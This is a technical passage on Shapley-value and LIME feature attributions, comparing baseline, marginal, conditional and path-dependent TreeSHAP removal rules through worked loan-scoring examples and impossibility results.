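where C(d,|S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. There is no ridge penalty. For the empty and the full coalition the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, which forces the surrogate to match both exactly. So φ_0 = v(∅), and the attributions must add up to v(D) − v(∅). Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, trace this regression form to work by Charnes and colleagues from 1988.

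Model k shows the regression at work. With (0,0) as the replacement values, v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 50, v({2}) = 0 and v({1,2}) = 10. The two single-feature coalitions have equal weight, so the regression minimises

(50 − φ_1)² + (0 − φ_2)², subject to φ_1 + φ_2 = 10,

and the solution is (30, −20). The average over orders agrees: x1 adds 50 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, and x2 adds 0 or −40. LIME produced the same two coefficients at ω = 1, though with an intercept of 10 instead of 0. The match between the coefficients is peculiar to two features. With three or more, equal weights on all masks generally give different numbers from the Shapley kernel.

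The Shapley kernel also weights altered inputs differently from LIME's kernel. LIME gives more weight to altered inputs closer to the original, whereas the Shapley kernel gives a coalition that keeps only one feature the same weight as a coalition that lacks only one, and gives mid-sized coalitions very little. With thirty features, a coalition of one has a weight of 1/30, and a coalition of fifteen has a weight of less than a billionth.

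*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) describes how the software draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to their kernel weights and fits the regression to that sample. With thirty features, about a quarter of the draws keep or remove a single feature, although only 60 of the more than a billion coalitions do so. The software estimates v(S) for each coalition by filling in the removed features with values from a set of background records and averaging the model's outputs. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 background records, this takes 200,000 queries. Lundberg and Lee found that fitting all the attributions together took fewer model evaluations to reach similar accuracy than earlier methods, which sampled orders separately for each feature.

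### Baseline, marginal and conditional values

Both the formula and the regression require a definition of v. Three definitions are common, each based on one of the replacement rules described earlier.

| Shapley values | v(S) | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | f(x_S, r_R), with r a fixed reference input | BShap |
| Marginal | E[f(x_S, X_R)], removed features drawn regardless of x_S | Random-baseline, interventional |
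| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | Observational, CES |

The earlier example with two identical columns shows how much the three versions can differ. The model is f = 10·x1, the input is (1,1), and the baseline version uses (0,0) as its reference.

| Rule | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Marginal | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Conditional | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

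When the coalition keeps x1, the output is 10 regardless of x2. The three rules give different values in the column for v({2}), where x2 stays at 1 and x1 is missing. The baseline rule sets x1 to 0, and the model returns 0. Marginal draws set x1 to 0 or 1 equally often, so the average output is 5. Conditional draws use only records with x2 = 1, all of which have x1 = 1, so the average output is 10.

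Two features have two orders, and each attribution is the average of two changes:

| Rule | x1 first, then x2 | x2 first, then x1 | Attributions (x1, x2) | Sum | v({1,2}) − v(∅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | x1 adds 10, x2 adds 0 | x2 adds 0, x1 adds 10 | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 − 0 |
| Marginal | x1 adds 5, x2 adds 0 | x2 adds 0, x1 adds 5 | (5, 0) | 5 | 10 − 5 |
| Conditional | x1 adds 5, x2 adds 0 | x2 adds 5, x1 adds 0 | (2.5, 2.5) | 5 | 10 − 5 |

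Janzing and colleagues work through the same example with f = x1, and their results are one tenth of the last two rows.

The baseline result explains the difference between the applicant's score of 10 and the reference applicant's 0, while the marginal result explains the difference between 10 and the average score of 5. The marginal result is the mean of the baseline results over all the records. A reference of (0,0) gives attributions of (10, 0) and a reference of (1,1) gives (0, 0), so the mean is (5, 0). The conditional result also explains the 5-point difference from the average, but it counts what each column reveals about the score. Knowing that the credit agency's column is yes is enough to predict a score of 10, so whichever column is added first gets all 5 points.

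Being able to choose the reference can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that someone refused a loan may want an explanation restricted to things they can change. If the reference has the same age as the applicant, age gets an attribution of zero and the other features account for the whole difference between the model's outputs for the two. But somebody has to choose the reference, and often no choice is clearly best.

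For a linear model the marginal values have a simple form, which Lundberg and Lee give:

φ_i = w_i·(x_i − mean of X_i).

If a score awards half a point per thousand of income and the average income is 40,000, an applicant with 30,000 gets −5 for income, which is the coefficient times the difference from the average. Janzing and colleagues used this formula as the correct answer in simulations with three and ten features, and for linear models fitted to smartphone sensor data. Marginal values matched it much better than conditional values. But the formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so conditional values could hardly have matched it better.

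Joint and independent marginal draws give the same attributions for f, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that the attributions differ when the model is a product of features. Suppose a model gives 10 points only if both columns are yes. Drawing whole records gives an average output of 5 and attributions of (2.5, 2.5). Drawing each column separately gives yes in both only a quarter of the time, which lowers the average output to 2.5 and raises the attributions to (3.75, 3.75).

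### Why the uniqueness theorem does not choose a rule

All three results for f satisfy all four axioms, even the conditional values, which give 2.5 to a column that f ignores. The null-player axiom is a condition on v, and under conditional draws v({2}) − v(∅) = 5, so x2 is not a null player. As Janzing and colleagues explain, the function that takes coalitions as its input depends on x2 even though the model does not. The replacement rule is already part of v before any axiom applies, and Shapley's theorem specifies how to divide a given value function, not which one to choose.

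Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem has the same condition, since it holds for a given mapping from masks to inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi review Shapley-based methods that retrain the model, average over various distributions or insert a baseline, and conclude that the variety of results makes the uniqueness claim meaningless. That goes a little too far, because the theorem does rule out other ways of dividing the same v, such as the fixed order. But it gives no reason to prefer (5, 0) to (2.5, 2.5).

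Sundararajan and Najmi get more out of the axioms by applying them to the model f instead of v. Conditional values then fail the null-player axiom, but this counts against them only if a feature that the model never uses should get no credit, which is a separate dispute. Sundararajan and Najmi also report a failure of linearity, but it depends on how they set up the comparison. In their example, the input is (5,5), a very rare record that either coordinate alone identifies. The model y² has an average of 2.5 and the model x an average of 1. They treat each model as having only one feature, so y gets 22.5 from y² and nothing from x. For the sum of the models they use both features, and y gets 13.25. If all three calculations use both features, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25.

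Sundararajan and Najmi also prove a uniqueness theorem with the axioms stated for f. Baseline Shapley values are the only method that satisfies linearity, the null-player axiom, symmetry and two further conditions: changing a feature's units must not alter its attribution, and if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. The theorem takes the reference as given, so it gives no basis for choosing one. Replacing the last condition with one about proportional shares makes integrated gradients the unique method instead. For the model (x1 + x2)³ at (5,1) with reference (0,0), baseline Shapley values are (170, 46) and integrated gradients gives (180, 36), both summing to 216.

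The rules also overlap. Marginal and conditional values are equal when features are independent. Baseline values are the limit of conditional values for an invented population in which each feature independently takes either its reference value or the explained input's value, as the probability of the latter approaches zero. Describing a value function as a conditional expectation therefore doesn't determine its attributions unless the distribution is also specified.

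### The symmetry example

Sundararajan and Najmi's best-known objection to averaging over data concerns a model that treats two features identically. Suppose a score is the sum of two independent grades, each either 1 or 2. A share p of applicants has a 2 for the first grade and a share q has a 2 for the second. For an applicant with (2,2), the attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the values are as follows:

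| v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4 | (0.1, 0.8) |

The model adds both grades in the same way, and the applicant has a 2 in each, yet the second grade gets eight times as much credit. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a violation of symmetry and warn that a reader may conclude that the model treats the two grades differently.

Janzing and colleagues reply that the result makes sense, because the attributions explain why this score differs from the average score. Nearly everyone has a 2 for the first grade, so this applicant's 2 explains little of that difference. They add that the symmetry axiom still holds for the value function, which is not symmetric here, since v({1}) is 3.2 and v({2}) is 3.9.

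Their reply is convincing, and Sundararajan and Najmi's statement of the axiom supports it. For baseline values, the axiom requires equal attributions only when the two features also have equal reference values. With the reference (1,2), the baseline values for the same applicant would be (1, 0), which does not violate the axiom because the reference values differ. For averages over data, the matching requirement is that the two features have the same distribution, as Sundararajan and Najmi say in their discussion of marginal values. The example gives no reason to prefer marginal or conditional draws, because the two are identical when the grades are independent.

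### What SHAP defines and what the software computes

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they proposed two simplifications. If the features are independent, marginal draws give the same average as conditional draws. If the model is also linear, a single query with the removed features set to their means gives that average too. KernelSHAP uses the first simplification, so it computes the marginal value. For the bank's and the agency's columns, which always agree, their definition gives (2.5, 2.5) and KernelSHAP gives (5, 0).

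Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP's software was right to use marginal values and that its conditional definition was wrong. When an analyst sets one input of a model, the other inputs stay as they were, even if the features are strongly correlated among real applicants. An average that describes such an intervention should therefore ignore those correlations, which is why marginal values are also called interventional. On this view, better estimates of the conditional distribution would make SHAP worse. Whitehouse and colleagues report that Lundberg and his co-authors later adopted the marginal value function, and that it now dominates both research and the most widely used packages.

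In the current SHAP library, users specify the removal rule separately from the model, in an object called a masker. The Independent masker for tables produces marginal values by averaging over a background dataset, which it cuts to 100 rows by default. For models made of decision trees, SHAP's tree explainer computes marginal values by default if the user supplies a background dataset and otherwise uses a rule called "tree_path_dependent". Version 0.47 (March 2025) introduced this automatic choice, and SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) show no change to it up to version 0.52 (May 2026). The marginal version was already the default for users with a reference dataset when *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) set out to prove that the algorithm works. The tree explainer in shapiq, another library, uses path-dependent mode by default.

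### Why path-dependent TreeSHAP is not conditional

TreeSHAP is a fast algorithm for computing exact Shapley values for tree models. It reads the splits of each tree, so it isn't strictly a black-box method. The path-dependent version needs no background data because a trained tree records how many training examples went down each branch. At a split on a kept feature, the algorithm follows the branch that the explained input takes. At a split on a removed feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the recorded counts.

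Those counts reflect some of the correlation in the data, which makes the rule look conditional. They reflect only the splits higher up the same path, though. Suppose the bank's and the agency's columns agree in most of 100 records: 45 are (0,0), 45 are (1,1), 5 are (0,1) and 5 are (1,0). A tree gives 10 points if both columns say yes and 0 otherwise. It splits on x1 first and checks x2 only if x1 is 1. For the input (1,1), the three rules give:

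| Rule | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | (2.75, 2.75) |
| Conditional | 4.5 | 9 | 9 | 10 | (2.75, 2.75) |
| Path-dependent | 4.5 | 9 | 5 | 10 | (4.75, 0.75) |

When x1 is kept and x2 removed, the path-dependent algorithm follows the branch where x1 = 1. Of the 50 records there, 45 have x2 = 1, so the average is 9, which is the true conditional value. When x2 is kept and x1 removed, the algorithm reaches the split on x1 first. The counts at that split are 50 and 50, and the algorithm cannot adjust them for x2 being 1, so it averages 0 and 10 equally and gets 5. Of the 50 records with x2 = 1, 45 also have x1 = 1, so the true conditional value is 9.

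The two columns are interchangeable in the model and the data, and marginal and conditional draws both give them equal credit. The path-dependent rule gives the column at the top of the tree more than six times as much credit as the other. A tree that checks x2 first would return the same score as this one for every input, but its path-dependent attributions would swap to (0.75, 4.75).

Scott Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the method implicitly assumes "the distribution generated by the tree". In this example, the path-dependent values are indeed conditional values for a population in which the agency's column is yes for 90% of applicants, whether the bank's column is yes or no. In the actual records, the agency's column is yes for half of the applicants and nearly always matches the bank's.

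## What an attribution can and cannot reveal, given the inputs queried

A perturbation method's only information about a model is the model's outputs at the inputs it queries. If two models return the same outputs at all of those inputs, they get the same attributions, however much they differ on other inputs.

Suppose that two models f and g agree at every input with positive weight in the perturbation space. For each coalition S, the value function averages the outputs over the same altered inputs with the same weights, so v(S) is the same for both models. An attribution is a weighted sum of these values, and the weights do not depend on the model, so the attributions are also equal. Other summaries, such as a Lasso or a decision tree fitted to the query results, are also identical as long as both models are queried with the same random masks or with enough of them for the sampling noise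 to vanish. Van Batenburg makes the same point about Shapley values.

The two identical columns show what follows from this. For the input (1,1), the three models from the earlier example have these Shapley values:

| Model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 10·x1 | (10, 0) | (5, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| h = 10·x2 | (0, 10) | (0, 5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| k = 10·x1 + 40·x1·(1 − x2) | (30, −20) | (15, −10) | (2.5, 2.5) |

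Only baseline and marginal removal query (1,0) and (0,1), the inputs where f and h differ. An auditor needs those queries to learn which column the bank's software reads, but not to learn how it scores real applicants, because f and h give every real applicant the same score.

Lin and colleagues name two guarantees of this kind. Weak implementation invariance means that models with the same output at every possible input get the same attributions. Any method that only queries the model has this guarantee. Path-dependent TreeSHAP lacks it, since it gave different attributions to the two trees with identical scores. Strong implementation invariance means that models get the same attributions if their outputs agree on the data support, even if they differ elsewhere. Of the three rules in the table, only conditional removal provides this guarantee.

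Equal attributions, however, don't prove that two models agree at the queried inputs. The linear model 30·x1 − 20·x2 has the same baseline values as k, yet it returns 30 at (1,0), where k returns 50. Günther and colleagues point out that once the reader knows the prediction, Shapley values give d equations for the remaining 2^d − 1 values of v. With four features, that is 4 equations for 15 unknowns.

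### When the queries cannot separate two features

An analyst who distrusts impossible records might query only (0,0) and (1,1). The outputs are 0 and 10, so LIME's regression can determine only that β_1 + β_2 = 10. The coefficients (10, 0), (0, 10) and (30, −20) all fit perfectly.

Software with a ridge penalty still returns a single answer. If both queries have a weight of 1, each coefficient is 5/(1 + λ). As λ shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach (5, 5), which has the smallest sum of squares of all pairs that add up to 10. The equal split comes from the penalty, and the analyst would get it for f, h and k alike. A Lasso penalty, which adds up absolute values instead of squares, is the same for every split from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so the result depends on the details of the solver.

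Whether the queries determine all the coefficients depends on the matrix Z, whose rows are the queried masks, each with a 1 in front for the intercept. Without a penalty, weighted least squares has a unique solution exactly when Z has rank d + 1, meaning that it contains d + 1 rows none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Here the rows are (1,0,0) and (1,1,1), so the rank is 2, but there are three coefficients to find. When the rank is too low, the queries may still determine some combinations of coefficients. They determine a combination c·β exactly when c is a weighted sum of the rows. Subtracting the first row from the second gives (0,1,1), so the queries determine β_1 + β_2. No weighted sum of the rows gives (0,1,0), so the value of β_1 alone remains unknown.

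Many queries do not guarantee that Z has enough rank. For the loan application with four features, the original row and the four rows that each lack one feature already reach the required rank of 5. Now suppose a rule always removes age and years in the job together, so that no applicant has worked longer than their age allows. Eight masks remain, but two columns of Z are identical, so its rank is only 4. The regression can then give only one joint number for age and years in the job, however many times the analyst queries those masks.

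A surrogate can be inaccurate even when full rank makes its coefficients unique. The four masks for two features have the required rank of 3, but LIME's coefficients for k still vary with the kernel. Adding a term for the product of the two mask entries gives the surrogate four coefficients, which the four masks can determine. The surrogate then reproduces k exactly, as 50·z1 − 40·z1·z2. With d features, a surrogate that includes every possible interaction has 2^d coefficients and needs all 2^d masks to determine them.

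Conditional Shapley values use all four masks, so they satisfy the rank condition, but they depend only on the model's outputs at (0,0) and (1,1). If the model returns a at (0,0) and b at (1,1), then v(∅) is (a + b)/2 and the other three coalitions have value b. Each attribution is therefore (b − a)/4. The two columns get equal credit for any model, so an analyst could predict the tie without querying the model.

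### Attributions that depend on untested outputs

Marginal removal does give f and h different attributions, but the difference depends on outputs that no data can check. Let a model return a at (0,0), b at (1,1), c at (1,0) and e at (0,1). For the input (1,1), its marginal Shapley values satisfy

φ_1 + φ_2 = (b − a)/2

φ_1 − φ_2 = (c − e)/2.

The sum of the attributions depends only on records that occur, while the difference between them depends only on records that never occur. Raising c from 10 to 50 turns f into k and increases the difference from 5 to 25, but it doesn't change any real applicant's score.

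*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows how general this is. Suppose that m hidden quantities generate the d features, with negligible noise. The features then obey d − m equations of the form Ψ(x) = 0. In the two-column case, home ownership is the one hidden quantity and the equation is x1 − x2 = 0. Adding a multiple of Ψ(x) to one of the inputs doesn't change the model's output on real data, because Ψ(x) is zero there. Since a multiple of any of the d − m functions Ψ can be added to any of the d inputs, every model belongs to a family with d·(d − m) adjustable constants, and no real data can distinguish its members.

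For f, replacing x1 with x1 − t·(x1 − x2) gives the model

10·(1 − t)·x1 + 10·t·x2,

with marginal Shapley values of (5 − 5t, 5t). Setting t = 0 gives f and t = 1 gives h, while t = −3 gives (20, −15). Any pair of numbers that adds up to 5 is the marginal explanation of some model in this family. The count of constants is also a minimum, since the multiplier can itself vary with the input. Model k results from replacing x1 with x1 + 4·x1·(x1 − x2).

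The training data don't determine which member of such a family is learned; that depends on the learning algorithm's defaults or its random seed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a related result in *The Attribution Impossibility*. If retrained models can rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can match each model, stay the same across retrainings and avoid ties. Conditional removal doesn't avoid this limit in the present example, because the stable answer it gives for f and h is a tie.

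The family can also include a model that does not use a chosen feature. If the other columns determine an applicant's sex, an analyst can write sex as a function of those columns and substitute that function into the model. The new model does not use the sex column, so its baseline and marginal attributions for sex are zero, but it returns the same output as the original for every real applicant.

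Frye and colleagues came close to this with a neural network that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for dependence on sex, and the resulting network made the same prediction as the original on 98.5% of the data. The new network's marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero, but the conditional values for the two networks remained similar, as the agreement argument would suggest. The zero correctly reflects that the penalty had removed the network's response to the sex column itself, but it is not evidence that the network treats men and women alike.

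### How far a change in the model can move an attribution

Two models rarely agree exactly, and Lin and colleagues extend the agreement argument to models that nearly do. Suppose that no output of f or g is larger than B in absolute size, and that the two differ by at most δ inside some region. Let Q again be the probability that a query for coalition S lands in that region. Then

|v_f(S) − v_g(S)| ≤ δ·Q + 2B·(1 − Q).

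A query inside the region contributes a gap of at most δ, and one outside contributes at most 2B. The models f and k agree on the data support, so δ = 0 there. With B = 50 and only x1 kept, marginal draws give Q = 1/2, so the bound is 50. The true gap is 20, because v({1}) is 10 for f and 30 for k.

If replacing one model with another changes no v(S) by more than Δ, then no difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) changes by more than 2Δ. A Shapley value is an average of such differences, so it also changes by at most 2Δ. Across d features, the Euclidean distance between the two models' attribution vectors is therefore at most 2Δ·√d. For baseline and marginal removal, Δ is the largest gap between the two models anywhere in the input space, while for conditional removal it is the largest gap on the data support.

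The largest gap between f and k is 40, so the bound for baseline and marginal removal is about 113. The actual distances are 28 for baseline removal and 14 for marginal removal. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are conservative, since they must hold for the worst pair of models. For conditional removal, the bound and the distance are both zero.

Lin and colleagues tested the theory by repeating the comparison of f and h with continuous features. They drew four normally distributed features, gave the first two a correlation of ρ and made the others independent. They then compared two logistic models, one with coefficients [5, 0, 3, 1] and the other with [0, 5, 3, 1]. At ρ = 1 the first two features are identical, so the models agree on all the data. Conditional Shapley values for the two models were nearly the same, while baseline and marginal values could differ widely. At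 lower correlations the models no longer agreed on the data, and the advantage of conditional removal shrank. LIME, RISE and the other summaries they tried gave similar results.

Conditional removal is robust to changes in the model, but it can be more sensitive than baseline or marginal removal to changes in the input. If the model's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, then v(S) also changes by at most L per unit under baseline and marginal removal. Under conditional removal the limit is L + 2BM, where M measures how quickly the distribution of the removed features shifts as the kept features change. M is zero for independent features. It can be very large for strongly correlated ones, because a small change in one feature implies a different range of values for another. In the simulation with four features, conditional attributions varied the most when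 Lin and colleagues changed the input.

Conditional removal also offers little protection where data are sparse. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that someone can manipulate conditional values by changing a model only in regions with few records. Suppose that 10 of the bank's 100,000 past applicants match the current one on age and years in the job. Conditional draws for that coalition use only those 10 people. Changing their scores can completely change v(S) while barely affecting the model's overall accuracy. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' bound, which depends on the largest gap anywhere on the support, even if it occurs at a rare record.

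*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) states the weakness more generally. Two models can be close throughout any region that contains less than all of the data, even 99.99% of it, and still have very different Shapley values, whether features are removed marginally or conditionally. Yeh and colleagues proposed "joint baseline" values as a remedy, and these are robust under their narrower definition of robustness but have the same weakness.

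### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues ask what a reader learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They start from a class of models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. They first keep only the models that give the observed prediction at x, then only those that would also give the same explanation there. An explanation is non-trivial if the second step removes at least one model. It is informative if the remaining models are less able, as a class, to fit random labels.

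The measure of that ability is the Rademacher complexity,

R_n = average of max_g (1/n)·Σ_i σ_i·g(x_i),

where the n points x_i come from the data distribution, each label σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the maximum runs over all models g in the class. If R_n stays the same after the second cut, the remaining models can match random patterns as well as before. The explanation has then not narrowed down how the model behaves on other data. An "explanation" that just repeats the score is a simple case, since it is perfectly accurate and rules out nothing.

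In the two-column example, a reader who sees a score of 10 and marginal attributions that add up to 5 can work out that the average score is 5, and hence that (0,0) scores 0. How those 5 points are split between the columns gives no information about real records, because φ_1 − φ_2 depends only on c and e.

In an example from Günther and colleagues, two features between 0 and 1 are always equal, so the data lie on the diagonal of a square. The possible models are constant on each cell of a grid, take values between −1 and 1 and have an average of zero. Because the reader already knows the average, the sum of the attributions adds no information. Marginal SHAP is then uninformative for every model in the class and every input, because whatever the outputs on the diagonal, some choice of values in the other cells produces the same attributions.

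Marginal SHAP is informative about grid models when the data cover the whole square and there are enough points. This result differs from the earlier one in more than the shape of the data, because here the reader doesn't know the model's average in advance, and the proof uses the sum of the attributions to find it.

Perturbations that cover the whole input space do not make an attribution informative if the class of models is rich enough. For decision trees of unlimited depth, Günther and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP is uninformative even when the data have a density, so that no feature is an exact function of the others. The marginal values at x depend only on the model's average and on its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with x. A deep tree can fit any finite set of points that share no coordinate with x, using leaves too small to contain any point that does,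 and it can still have any average.

The same holds for sums of one-feature functions if each function is a tree of unlimited depth, because knowing such a function's value at one point puts almost no limit on its values elsewhere. This is true even though marginal SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to the sum exactly, apart from subtracting its average.

For trees with a fixed maximum depth, SHAP is informative once n is large enough. The same SHAP values for a tree of depth three can therefore be informative to a reader who knows about the depth limit but not to one who doesn't. Günther and colleagues conclude that developers could make explanations informative by disclosing such limits. Another option is to attach a guarantee about a whole neighbourhood. They prove that this makes gradients informative if the guarantee limits how fast the gradient changes nearby and the class has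 bounded gradients.

These theorems assume exact attributions, so better estimation cannot get around them. They concern one explanation at a time, and the definition gives only a yes or no, not a measure of how much a reader learns. Günther and colleagues also consider the objection that a local explanation is supposed to account for one decision, not to help reconstruct the model. They reply that practical methods probe the model at other inputs, so the explanation necessarily limits which models could have produced it. That is true, but an explanation can also be useful in a way the definition does not count. An applicant who learns that her debt, compared with the average customer's, lowered her score by 9 points has learned a fact about two scores, even if that fact does not help anyone predict another score.

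### What an attribution implies about small changes

An applicant might ask more specifically whether a slightly lower debt would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study such questions for methods that satisfy two conditions, completeness and linearity. Completeness is the efficiency axiom with v(∅) set to the average output over the reference data. Linearity requires that, if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

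The central construction needs only one feature. Suppose the score depends on debt alone and is 62 at the applicant's debt of 12,000. By linearity the other features get zero, so completeness makes the attribution for debt 62 minus the average score. Suppose also that, near 12,000, each extra thousand of debt lowers the score by one point in model A and raises it by one point in model B. Changing the scores only at debts far from 12,000 can bring both averages to 52. Debt then gets +10 in both models, although paying off some of it would raise the score in A and lower it in B. If both averages were 62 instead, debt would get zero in both models, even though the score still responds to it.

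From this Bilodeau and colleagues derive a limit on any test that uses only the attributions. Sensitivity here is the test's lowest chance of recognising a model with one behaviour, such as a rising score. Specificity is its lowest chance of recognising a model with the contrasting behaviour. For every complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which a reader can match by tossing a coin.

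The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood being studied. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size are. The theorem does not cover conditional Shapley values when features are correlated, because they violate linearity. For example, x2 receives an attribution of 2.5 in the model 10·x1, which does not use x2. The theorem does not cover LIME either, because its coefficients need not satisfy completeness.

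More queries would not help here, because the theorem holds even for exact attributions. Models A and B differ at inputs that the method can query, but averaging those outputs into one number hides the difference. The agreement argument is separate, because it concerns information that the queries never collect.

The theorem covers the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose and whether it varied much. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these outcomes at close to chance level in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but not on images. The version of LIME in these experiments added random noise centred on the input, so its perturbations were much more local than those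 of the standard tabular code. SHAP filled in values from the whole training set, so its attributions described a much larger change than the changes being tested.

Some questions remain answerable. If the model is linear, all the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover its local behaviour, and for sufficiently small changes the gradient is reliable. For larger changes, an analyst can query the model directly in the neighbourhood of interest. Suppose that the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that n random queries within a distance δ can detect an effect of size ε with probability

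1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detection with over 90% probability takes roughly 20,000 queries.

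## Do a model's outputs on unrealistic inputs count?

In the two-column example, nobody owns a home according to the bank but not according to the credit agency. Marginal Shapley values nevertheless depend on the score that such an applicant would get. The main objection to this is the extrapolation argument, which has four steps:

1. Removing a feature and filling the gap from elsewhere creates off-support inputs.
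2. Training does little to control the model's outputs at those inputs.
3. The explanation method uses those outputs to compute the attribution.
4. The attribution may therefore not describe the model as people actually use it.

Frye and colleagues describe evaluating a model on unrealistic inputs as a garbage-in-garbage-out problem and consider it the clearest reason to avoid marginal draws. In their paper on *shapr*, a software package for conditional Shapley values, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's output at an implausible combination of feature values has little practical relevance. They think marginal Shapley values remain popular because they are simpler to compute and have easy-to-use software.

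### How often removal creates unrealistic inputs

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, point out that mixing values from different records can produce a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic, a person who finished high school before being born, or someone who lives in both Idaho and Los Angeles County. When they shuffled one column in a housing dataset and one in a dataset of body measurements, some of the resulting points were far from any real neighbourhood or physique.

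How often this happens depends on the data and on which features the method keeps. For the bank's and the agency's columns, half the marginal draws that keep exactly one column are impossible. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses a loan dataset in which an applicant's age determines a second column, life stage. Of the six representative applicants it lists, two are young, two are middle-aged and two are older. If a method keeps an age of 35 and takes the other values from one of these six at random, it pairs 35 with the wrong life stage two times out of three.

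*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) compared LIME's perturbed inputs with training data, using a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, and found significant differences. In some cases, the surrogate fitted the black box less well when the difference was larger. The test does not measure how many of the perturbed inputs were impossible. Inputs sampled close to one applicant would differ from the training data as a whole even if they were all realistic.

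The first step of the argument fails if the features are independent, because any mixture of records is then plausible. It also fails if the replacement values are drawn from their exact conditional distribution. In other cases, there is no sharp boundary between realistic and unrealistic inputs, and Mase and colleagues note that no method reliably shows where the support of a distribution ends. A very young defendant with the longest list of arrests in the data is extremely unlikely but not impossible, so calling that defendant unrealistic is a judgement.

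### How models behave away from their data

Most of the evidence on this comes from permutation importance, an older relative of the Shapley methods that Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. It measures how much worse a model predicts when an analyst shuffles one column:

importance of j = Σ_i [L(y_i, f(row i with x_j taken from another row)) − L(y_i, f(row i))],

where y_i is the actual outcome for row i and L measures the error. In the terms used earlier, this combines marginal draws with the remove-one-feature summary and applies them to the model's error over a whole dataset.

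Hooker and Mentch argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019; 2021 version with Zhou titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*) that shuffling a feature forces a model to extrapolate whenever that feature is correlated with others. For example, if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests it on pregnant men.

They tested the idea on simulated data, where the correct ranking of the features was known. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Each feature was uniform between 0 and 1, and all were independent except the first two, which had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. With 2,000 observations and no correlation, linear models, random forests and neural networks all ranked the features correctly.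 When the correlation parameter was 0.9, the forests and networks ranked the two correlated features above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models still ranked all the features correctly.

A simpler simulation shows why the forests went wrong. The outcome was x1 plus noise, x2 had no effect, and the two features were so strongly correlated that nearly all the data lay along the diagonal of a square. The forests' predictions correctly did not depend on x2 near the diagonal, but they did in the empty corners. A tree predicts an average of training outcomes, and for a point such as (0.9, 0.1) the nearest outcomes come from one end of the diagonal or the other. Some trees therefore predict about 0.9 and others about 0.1, although the right answer is 0.9. Shuffling x2 moves many points into those corners, so x2 appears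 to matter. The neural networks had a different problem in the corners, where their predictions varied much more from one trained network to the next.

Linear models do not have this problem because their coefficients determine their output for every combination of feature values. The data can determine the coefficients of two correlated features as long as the features are not identical. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch prove that the expected importance of feature j is 2·β_j²·Σ_i(x_ij − mean of x_j)², which contains no term for correlations with other features.

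A penalty on a model's coefficients affects its outputs everywhere, which is an exception to the claim that training does not control outputs away from the data. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020) make a strong version of that claim in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, writing that a model sees few if any impossible inputs in training, so its predictions there "cannot have been regularized suitably". If the bank fits a linear model to its two identical columns with a very small ridge penalty, the fitted model is 5·x1 + 5·x2, which returns 5 at (1,0). The penalty determines that output without any evidence about what such an applicant should score. The weaker claim that no data can check the output still holds.

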